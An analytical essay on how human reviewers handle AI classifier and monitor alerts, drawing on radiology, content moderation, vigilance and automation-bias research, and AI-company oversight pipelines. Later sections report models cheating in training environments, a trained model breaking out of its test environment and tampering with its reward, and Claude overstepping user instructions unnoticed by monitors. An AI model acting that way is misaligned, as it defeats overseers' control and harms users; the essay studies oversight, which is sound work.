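In radiology, the cases that a filter would leave for people take longer to read. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays, with AI results for two months and without them for another two. In the months without AI results, they averaged 18.4 seconds on X-rays in which the software had detected an abnormality and 13.1 seconds on the rest. They couldn't see the results, so the results can't have slowed them down. Some of the extra 40% may be time spent describing what they found rather than difficulty in judging it.

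*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists who used the AI software spent a mean of 39 seconds on mammograms it had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The software tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI-supported group as normal. Leaving those unread would have saved about 46% of the reading time. However, the radiologists could see the tags and may have hurried through the mammograms marked normal.

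The same study gives some reason to think that a good filter improves people's decisions. The researchers calculated that if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged mammograms, recalls for further tests would have been 15% lower than in the group without AI support, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers. Most of the fall in recalls would have come from healthy women whom radiologists had recalled despite the normal tag. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled a milder change, in which software replaced one of the two readers for mammograms it judged negative. In the model, workload fell by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, without missing any cancer that routine screening had found.

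Both calculations assume that radiologists would read the remaining images as they do now. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, doubt this. They expect a list of complex cases to be more tiring, and they worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal chest may change their idea of what normal looks like. They suggest putting some normal X-rays back into the list at random. These are expert opinions that nobody in these studies tested.

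The best example of easy cases being left for people comes from Reddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million actions by the moderators of 24 forums. About one in seven actions belonged to a disputed case, in which different moderators had made opposite decisions. The study also measured how much a comment's text helped a trained model predict the final decision. Compared with undisputed cases that only people had handled, the text helped less when people had disagreed with each other and more when people had corrected a bot.

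Many of the bots' errors were crude. One bot removed a joke about body fat because it contained "europoor", a word on a racism filter's list. A person can see that mistake at once. The logs end in November 2022, and a modern language model would make fewer such mistakes. The remaining mistakes might well be harder for people to spot, so the Reddit result is a weak guide to what reviewers at an AI company now see.

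Poor tools can also make the work harder even when the cases stay the same. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators, and 12 said their AI tools made their jobs harder (*AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, The Star, 2025). One said moderators couldn't rely on the tools' suggestions.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) offers some direct support for Bainbridge. It studied a European bank whose software closed the money-laundering alerts with the lowest risk scores. This cut investigators' workload by about 20%, and they noticed that the remaining alerts were more complex. The study drew on 23 interviews with staff in several departments and did not measure complexity. Closing 20% of alerts should change the mix only modestly. If 20 of every 100 alerts are hard and software closes 20 easy ones, the hard share rises to 25%, and the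 reviewer's accuracy in the worked example falls from 90% to just under 89%.

Software can also make the remaining alerts easier to judge. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a detector for money mules, people who move stolen funds through their accounts, that uses a language model to explain each alert. The three analysts who used it for a month reported less mental effort, but that is a small group, and the study had no independent measure of accuracy. An explanation can also make a wrong alert more persuasive.

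Security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible break-ins, resemble misuse review more closely. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months at a university's centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. Most alerts were harmless. Analysts spent much of each shift copying addresses and names between systems, and little of it deciding whether an intrusion was real. The team built an AI agent that gathered the evidence and drafted a report, and estimated that it saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per alert. The agent took over the tedious part of every alert, but analysts still received the easy alerts. If investigators at AI companies also spend most of their time assembling context, the same approach could save them a lot of work without giving them a harder set of cases.

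### If people are no longer the better judge

The argument for sending hard cases to people depends on people judging them better, which may stop being true as models improve. Bainbridge described a version of this problem, in which a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, then asks a person to check the computer's decisions. It is then unclear whose answer the company should accept when the two disagree. She called this an impossible task, and thought people could only judge at a more general level whether the decisions were acceptable.

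Companies are already acting as though models are good enough for much of the work. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, cites insiders who said that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. For some types of content, the share could exceed 90%. Cost is a large part of the reason, so the change doesn't prove that the models judge better than people.

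The Reddit study seems to suggest the opposite. On disputes between human moderators, the best model scored about 0.51, when guessing would score roughly 0.5. But that model, Llama 70B, is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. The researchers also counted the moderators' final decision as correct, so no model could have shown better judgement than the moderators.

Whether people keep an advantage over models probably depends on what makes a case hard. They are likely to lose it first on long and technical cases, because a model can read a whole run in minutes and doesn't get tired. They could also lose their advantage in finding context, since a company can give software access to the same records, as the security centre did. On disguised cases, neither people nor models can be sure how well they have done.

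Cases that are ambiguous under the policy are different, because someone has to decide what the rule should mean before anyone can call a verdict correct. A model may predict the policy team's answer very well, but the team is still responsible for it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves people in charge of writing policies and of designing, training and evaluating the AI systems. People in that role would judge fewer cases, and each ruling would affect many more users. They would still need to read real cases to keep understanding the problems their rules address.

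A weaker judge can also be useful if it makes different mistakes. In the German screening study, the software raised an alert when radiologists cleared a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. Those alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, fewer than three recalls per cancer. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer, about 95 recalls per cancer. The radiologists' check was much less efficient, but it found 20 cancers that the software alone would have missed. An AI company might accept 95 false alarms to catch one person building a biological weapon. It has another reason to keep a human check in misalignment review, where the monitor is often closely related to the model it watches and may make the same mistakes.

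## Vigilance and the search for rare cases

A human check is worth keeping only if the person doing it reads carefully. In the running example, each reviewer gets 120 alerts a shift, with about one real violation among them. Psychologists have found two reasons why people in that position miss things they are able to recognise. The first is the vigilance decrement, which means that people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. The second is the prevalence effect, which means that people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. This can affect even someone who has just started.

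The decrement is not clearly separate from ordinary fatigue, and *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* treats it as one of the best-studied forms of cognitive fatigue. But the decrement can set in within half an hour in a well-rested reviewer, and a brief interruption may undo it, whereas a reviewer who slept badly may do poorly from the first case of the morning.

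### Mackworth's clock test

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators watched for blips on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition* recounts that they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but missed more and more signals as the watch went on.

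Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock-like dial in experiments published in 1948. The pointer moved in single steps, and participants had to report the occasional double step. Sessions lasted about two hours, and detection was reliably lower after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves with a similar decline from three laboratories, where the tasks had about 30 signals an hour. That is one every two minutes, while the person reviewing alerts sees about one real violation in eight hours.

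A half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. American airports limit screeners to 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) set out to test whether that was the best length, and wrote that nobody was sure where the limit came from.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard and stressful mental work, which uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) calls this the predominant account. The main rival account is boredom: the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so they start thinking about something else. The telephone call seems to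 favour the boredom account, since answering a phone is not a rest.

A third theory, which combines the two, holds that people keep the same amount of attention throughout but gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task. The 2022 study tested this theory and found that control and vigilance declined together. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers all the findings and think several causes often operate at once. The dispute has some practical importance because an exhausted reviewer needs rest, while a bored one might do better with more demanding work.

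Another explanation is that people may begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this as a major cause of the decline. If so, this part of the decline might not appear during the shift of a reviewer with a year's experience, who already knows that nearly all alerts are false and would miss real cases from the first alert.

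### Searching for rare targets

The best-known demonstration of the prevalence effect is an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, published in 2005. Participants searched for targets in pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. The participants were 20 young adults, who looked for a tool in pictures of three to 18 objects.

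| Pictures containing a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease.

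Later evidence from professionals makes their conclusion look too optimistic. Wolfe and colleagues found the effect in trained airport screeners in 2013, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as particularly stubborn. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists had time to look again but still missed about 30% of these cancers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Six radiologists missed far fewer when they later read all 100 mammograms in one session. The session differed from routine work in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

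The study closest to misuse review is *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), which gave participants a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", since a filter that stops more attacks leaves its users worse at noticing the rest. The experiment was small. The security company Kaspersky puts the number of participants at 33, all students, and at a rate of 1% each person faced only three attacks.

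An attacker could also cause this on purpose by sending harmless requests to use up reviewers' time. Real violations would then be rarer in the queue, and reviewers would probably miss more of them.

### Sensitivity, criterion and unread cases

A reviewer who misses more violations may have become worse at telling them from innocent cases, or may have started to demand more evidence before flagging a case. Signal detection theory, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent applied to vigilance in the early 1960s, distinguishes between these explanations.

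The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Violations look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer calls a case a violation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and innocent cases average zero, then

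share of violations caught = Φ(d′ − criterion)

share of innocent cases judged violations = Φ(−criterion),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The reviewer in the deferral calculation missed 20% of violations and acted against 5% of innocent users, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.49 and a criterion of 1.64. The table shows three ways this reviewer's misses could double.

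| Reviewer | d′ | Criterion | Violations missed | Innocent cases judged violations | Alerts judged violations, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.49 | 1.64 | 20% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Demands more evidence | 2.49 | 2.23 | 40% | 1.3% | 2.2 |
| Has lost sensitivity | 1.90 | 1.64 | 40% | 5% | 6.6 |
| Clears a quarter of cases unread | 2.49 on cases read | 1.64 on cases read | 40% | 3.8% | 5.1 |

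The last column is useful because a company can observe it without knowing which verdicts were correct. A reviewer whose criterion has become stricter reports about a third as many violations as before, but one who has lost sensitivity reports almost the same number, so the loss is very hard to see.

The remedies differ too. A reviewer who demands too much evidence can still tell violations from harmless cases, and may respond to a clear explanation of the harm a missed violation can do, or to planted cases that make violations less rare. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs better evidence or training. If a manager just tells them to report more, most of the extra reports will be false alarms. Neither kind of remedy does much for a reviewer who isn't reading the cases.

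The evidence suggests that the prevalence effect is mainly a shift in criterion. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reproduces the abstract of a later baggage-search experiment by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, in which the share of bags with a target rose and fell over 1,000 trials. Participants' criterion became stricter as targets became rarer and looser as they became more common. They also decided more quickly that a bag was safe when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change. Time on the task can't explain this, because the criterion moved in both directions during the session.

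The vigilance decrement is more disputed. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch, with an average effect size of 0.71. David Thomson and colleagues later objected that participants in many modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms. If their criterion becomes stricter, detections drop but false alarms can hardly fall any further, so the calculated sensitivity falls even if their actual sensitivity has not changed.

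To test this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures and included the names of other creatures as lures. When they compared responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Other researchers disputed their reasoning, and Klein and Feltmate think the experimenters went too far in implying that sensitivity never falls.

Inattention can create the same false impression. For the last reviewer in the table, calculating from the overall error rates gives a d′ of 2.03 and a criterion of 1.78, which wrongly suggests that both changed. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large study that found evidence of lapses where there had appeared to be evidence of lost sensitivity.

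How fast events arrive may also matter. A review in the 1970s found that sensitivity fell mainly when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, though See's meta-analysis found sensitivity losses in many other tasks. Alerts arrive about a hundred times more slowly, so a strict criterion or inattention is more likely to be the problem than a loss of sensitivity, although reviewers also compare each alert with a remembered policy.

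### The effect of feedback

Reviewers at AI companies seldom learn whether a verdict was right, and this could reverse the prevalence effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 10%. Participants became stricter about what counted as blue when they learned after each dot whether they were right, and looser when they didn't, calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

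In earlier work, people had also loosened their criteria when judging whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Those judgments are much closer to identifying policy violations than judging dots is. A reviewer who rarely sees a real threat might therefore begin to treat angry jokes as threats.

But Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback either, and those participants still missed more tools when tools were rare. This may be because a dot is in plain view and only has to be classified, while a tool has to be found among other objects first. If that is the reason, the same reviewer could overlook a violation buried in a long conversation and also wrongly ban someone over a borderline joke. In a second experiment, with shapes, Lyu and colleagues did not find the loosening when participants had just finished a round with feedback, so occasional correction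 may affect later work for some time.

### A queue at 1% and a queue at 50%

An AI company can change what share of its alerts are real by moving the classifier's threshold, whereas airport screeners can't change how many passengers carry weapons. A reviewer who handles 120 alerts a shift sees about one violation at 1% precision and about 60 at 50%.

Suppose the original reviewer, with a d′ of 2.49, tries to make as few mistakes as possible. With the best criterion for the 50% queue, the reviewer misses 11% of violations and wrongly reports 11% of innocent cases. With the best criterion for the 1% queue, the reviewer wrongly reports only 0.1% of innocent cases and is right more than 99% of the time, but misses 73% of violations. If a miss counts as 20 times as bad as a wrongful action, as in the deferral calculation, the best criterion for the 1% queue lowers the miss rate to 27%. A company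 that pays reviewers for overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss violations, and this incentive grows stronger as violations become rarer.

Real people adjust much less than you would expect from the 73%. The next table applies the miss rates that Fleck and Mitroff measured when searchers could not correct their responses to three of the thresholds in the running example. Each precision is matched to the nearest prevalence they tested.

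| Threshold | Precision | Violations flagged | Assumed miss rate | Violations found | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.9% | 95 | 31% | 66 | 673 |
| High | 7.4% | 80 | 19% | 65 | 72 |
| Very high | 33% | 50 | 10% | 45 | 10 |

On these assumptions, the lower threshold requires 600 extra hours of reading a day and finds one more violation, because the reviewers miss nearly all the extra violations that the classifier flags. With the miss rates from the group that could correct its answers, reviewers would find about 14 more in the same 600 hours. Neither set of figures comes from people reading conversations, so a company would have to measure its own reviewers' miss rates. The comparison does show that a company can't choose a threshold from the classifier's recall alone.

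Higher precision helps less if most violations are of one kind. A shift with 60 violations might contain 59 cases of spam and one request for help with a weapon, so the weapon request is still rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the very rarest (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

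Vague instructions make this worse. In *How did I miss that?*, participants searched the same pictures for specific objects and for anything in a broader category. When only a fifth of the targets came from the broader category, people missed 37.5% of those targets and 5% of the specific objects. Even when the two kinds were equally common, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects. A reviewer with a list of known violations and a general instruction to report "anything else concerning" has much the same task.

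### How well the experiments fit AI review

In the classic vigilance experiments, the signal vanished if the watcher missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening images stay up until the expert moves on. Transcripts also stay available until the reviewer moves on. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while baggage screeners take three to five seconds and radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each alert has time to notice a slip and may be able to reopen the case.

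Extra time prevents accidental keypresses, but it doesn't make reviewers keep looking. Radiologists never look directly at more than a third of the cancers they miss, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people inspect fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. Similarly, a researcher who found the last 20 agent runs harmless may skim the middle of a 34-hour run and miss the one command that matters.

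Bulk triage of alerts most closely matches the prevalence experiments, especially when reviewers dismiss most alerts in seconds. Cases arrive one after another, the verdict is usually "nothing there", and speed matters. According to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British security research centre, expectations of rarity build up slowly and outweigh both recent cases and predictions, so a short-term change in the queue may not help much. If a better filter raises precision from 1% to 30% overnight, experienced reviewers may keep treating almost every alert as harmless for a while.

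Watching an agent live, ready to stop it, is the review task closest to Mackworth's clock. A destructive command may take a second, and afterwards the record is useful only for working out what happened. In OpenAI's arrangement, software watches the agent and pages people when something looks wrong, so they don't have to stay alert for hours, but they do have to take each page seriously.

Reading random samples of cleared traffic looks like an extreme case of the same problem. If one in two million cleared conversations contains a violation, someone who reads 120 a day would need more than 70 years of working days, on average, to come across one. No vigilance experiment has used targets nearly that rare, and at that rate the reader's attentiveness hardly matters.

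Open-ended investigation has little in common with these experiments. An investigator starts with a suspicion and chooses what to look at next, so the work is neither monotonous nor a search for something that is usually absent. Parts of it can still be tedious, such as reading thousands of near-identical messages. Investigators whose leads nearly always turn out to be real may face a different risk. People in Wolfe and Van Wert's study raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target. An investigator used to finding coordinated campaigns might similarly see one in a group of unrelated websites that share a host.

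## Trusting the classifier too much, and dismissing its alerts

Reviewers usually see the classifier's result before they read the case. If they trust it too much, they confirm false alarms and overlook whatever the classifier didn't flag. If it has raised too many false alarms, they may dismiss a real violation as another one. The same reviewer can make both mistakes in one shift, for example by accepting every spam alert, where the classifier is usually right, and dismissing every hacking alert, where it is usually wrong.

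### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable reliance

Automation bias means giving an automated verdict more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong verdict, for instance by banning a novelist because the classifier labelled a murder scene as a threat. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software didn't flag it. For instance, a researcher might study the three commands a monitor highlighted and skip a fourth that deleted a database.

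Complacency is a failure to check. A complacent reviewer confirms the classifier's verdict without opening the conversation, while a reviewer with automation bias may read every word and still trust the verdict over their own judgment. The two overlap, and experiments often can't separate them, but they need different remedies. Forcing reviewers to open the conversation won't help a reviewer who already reads it and defers anyway.

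Deferring to a more accurate classifier can also be sensible. Suppose violations and innocent cases are equally common, a classifier labels 90% of cases correctly, a reviewer labels 75% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 30% of cases, and the classifier will be right in three-quarters of those. A reviewer who knew only these figures should defer to the classifier whenever they disagree.

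If the reviewer always defers to the classifier, the classifier makes every final decision, and the company is paying for a review that can't change anything. The company would do better to record the reviewer's opinion before the reviewer defers. The two disagree in 30% of cases, which include the 7.5% of all cases where the reviewer is right and the classifier is wrong. A third person who looked only at the disagreements could find some of these errors.

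People who agree with a classifier's mistakes aren't necessarily biased, since they might have made the same mistakes alone. A fair test compares their accuracy with and without the classifier's advice, separately for cases where the advice is right and where it is wrong.

### Watching an imperfect monitor

The classic experiments on complacency come from aviation research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested 40 people on a flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of them.

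Twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The program fixed the faults it detected, and participants had ten seconds to notice each one it missed. For half the participants, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

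All the participants knew the program was imperfect. After the fourth block, those with the changing program were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant program still caught few. It made no significant difference whether the constant program caught 14 faults or nine. The program's steadiness, more than its quality, seems to have made people complacent. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off. The people who had worked with the constant program improved, but they still did worse than the others.

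Parasuraman and colleagues also report in the 1993 paper that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected the program's failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the program was. An investigator who only reviews may therefore check a classifier better than an engineer who responds to its alerts between other jobs.

The experiment is only loosely comparable to AI review, because even the better program missed a fault every five minutes on average, while a reviewer may go days without seeing the classifier make a serious mistake. Participants could also see the program's misses, since a gauge stayed off centre for ten seconds unless they corrected it sooner. AI companies change their classifiers often, but this is unlikely to keep reviewers alert if they seldom find out what the classifier got wrong.

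### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

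| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study did not test the same readers without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones.

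Those were mainly errors of commission. The trade article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of errors of omission. When the software wrongly gave no warning, the share of cancers that the median reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at those images less, so complacency probably explains part of the drop.

A reviewer could also trust a monitor too much within a single alert. If the monitor highlights one passage of a long agent run, the reviewer may assume the rest is harmless, even though the monitor may have missed something there.

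### How false alarms lead people to ignore true ones

Investigators may also dismiss alerts because many have been false, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students do a task while alarms went off, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms being true. About nine in ten students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If only a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds at that rate and can't tell true alarms from false ones will ignore three-quarters of the real emergencies.

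At the 0.9% precision of the running example, the same habit would lead reviewers to ignore more than 99% of real violations. They should do far better than that, because they can read the alert. But how carefully they read it may depend on how often earlier alerts of the same kind were false.

Frequent false alerts don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres, where about 45% of the alerts were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers could see the aircraft's paths and often acted before the alert. A reviewer with easy access to the underlying record may be protected in the same way, although the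 problem is much milder when 45% of alerts are false than when 99% are.

The alert queues in security operations centres are closer to those of AI companies. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who work in these centres. Many of the alarms that analysts called false were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software had correctly detected an activity that someone had a legitimate reason for. The script that logs in to a long list of servers would be a benign trigger if the user's company owned the servers. A more accurate detector can't remove this kind of false alarm unless it also has information about who is allowed to do what.

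### Approving a coding agent's commands

The largest published set of figures on this kind of habit covers users, not investigators. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts.

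A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, a classifier that checks commands so that the user doesn't have to, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

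| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They added little protection against the dangerous commands it missed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

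The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since each person saw only one dangerous command, some of this difference may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own code, and Anthropic was defending its decision to replace the prompts. Investigators have more training and time, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how they would do.

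The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People can reject a plan just because they want something different, but they must at least have looked at it. They seem to pay more attention to a substantial question than to another yes-or-no prompt in the middle of their work. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the yes-or-no prompts altogether.

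### Anthropic's dismissed flags

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed alerts about training environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns a score. Some environments were broken, and others let a model earn a high score by cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to rule on each flag.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expected to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise.

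Real defects were fairly common here, unlike in the running example, where almost all alerts are false. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month. During that freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. The growing backlog is therefore a likelier cause of the dismissals than the rarity of defects, though some reviewers may have mistaken a cheat for a clever solution. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags were wrongly dismissed or what reasons reviewers gave, so it's hard to know how much alert fatigue contributed.

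An experiment shows why these flags mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Anthropic suspects the flaws left in its ordinary training may have contributed to the break-ins of 2026, though it doesn't claim they were the only cause.

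Anthropic has good reason to demand more evidence for dismissing a flag on a training environment than for dismissing a misuse alert. Wrongly dismissing a misuse alert usually leaves one account open, but the same mistake with a training environment can affect a model that millions of people will use.

### Reading the summary instead of the record

An investigator can check a wrong verdict against the evidence, but one who reads only an AI-written summary can't notice what it leaves out. Suppose summaries include the decisive fact for 90% of real violations, and investigators recognise a violation 80% of the time when that fact is there. If they never open the full record, they will catch 72% of violations. Training that raised their recognition to 95% would bring the total to 85.5%, but further training could never take it past 90%. Adding a second investigator who reads the same summary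 wouldn't raise that limit.

As of April 2026, Anthropic's pipeline for reviewing its own models relied on summaries to choose which runs researchers read. To test the stage that filters and summarises one monitor's flags, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. The stage surfaced four, but with only five attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real cases the new ones would miss.

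A summary can also repeat the agent's own excuses. In the PyPI incident, the monitors that relied on the model's chain of thought accepted its belief that it was in a simulation. Auto mode avoids this by showing the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's actions, so that Claude's own messages can't persuade it to approve a command. When Anthropic included Claude's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier was worse at catching cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

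This design leaves out information that an investigator might need. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or invented it. A sensible summary would list the agent's actions first and its explanations separately, with links to the record for both.

An alert should quote the user's instructions instead of interpreting them. Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which didn't clearly authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. Quoting the user's words gives investigators a chance to catch this kind of mistake, which they would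 probably repeat if they read only "the user authorised this".

### Which kinds of help mislead reviewers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving people an AI's findings. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

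The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority's verdict on those sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

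The researchers then ran ten experiments on sentences where the fact-checker was less confident, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table compares the main kinds of help against no help for the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
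| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | Slightly less accurate, but not clearly |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (84% to 86%) | Less accurate |
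| Two opposing arguments, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The full explanation made people more likely to agree with the fact-checker's verdict but no better at judging it. It helped most when the fact-checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They raised average accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, even though the fact-checker was worse than people at judging them. It could still find useful evidence when its verdict was wrong.

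The two opposing arguments neither misled people nor helped them. They contained twice as much text as any other kind of assistance, so people may have stopped reading.

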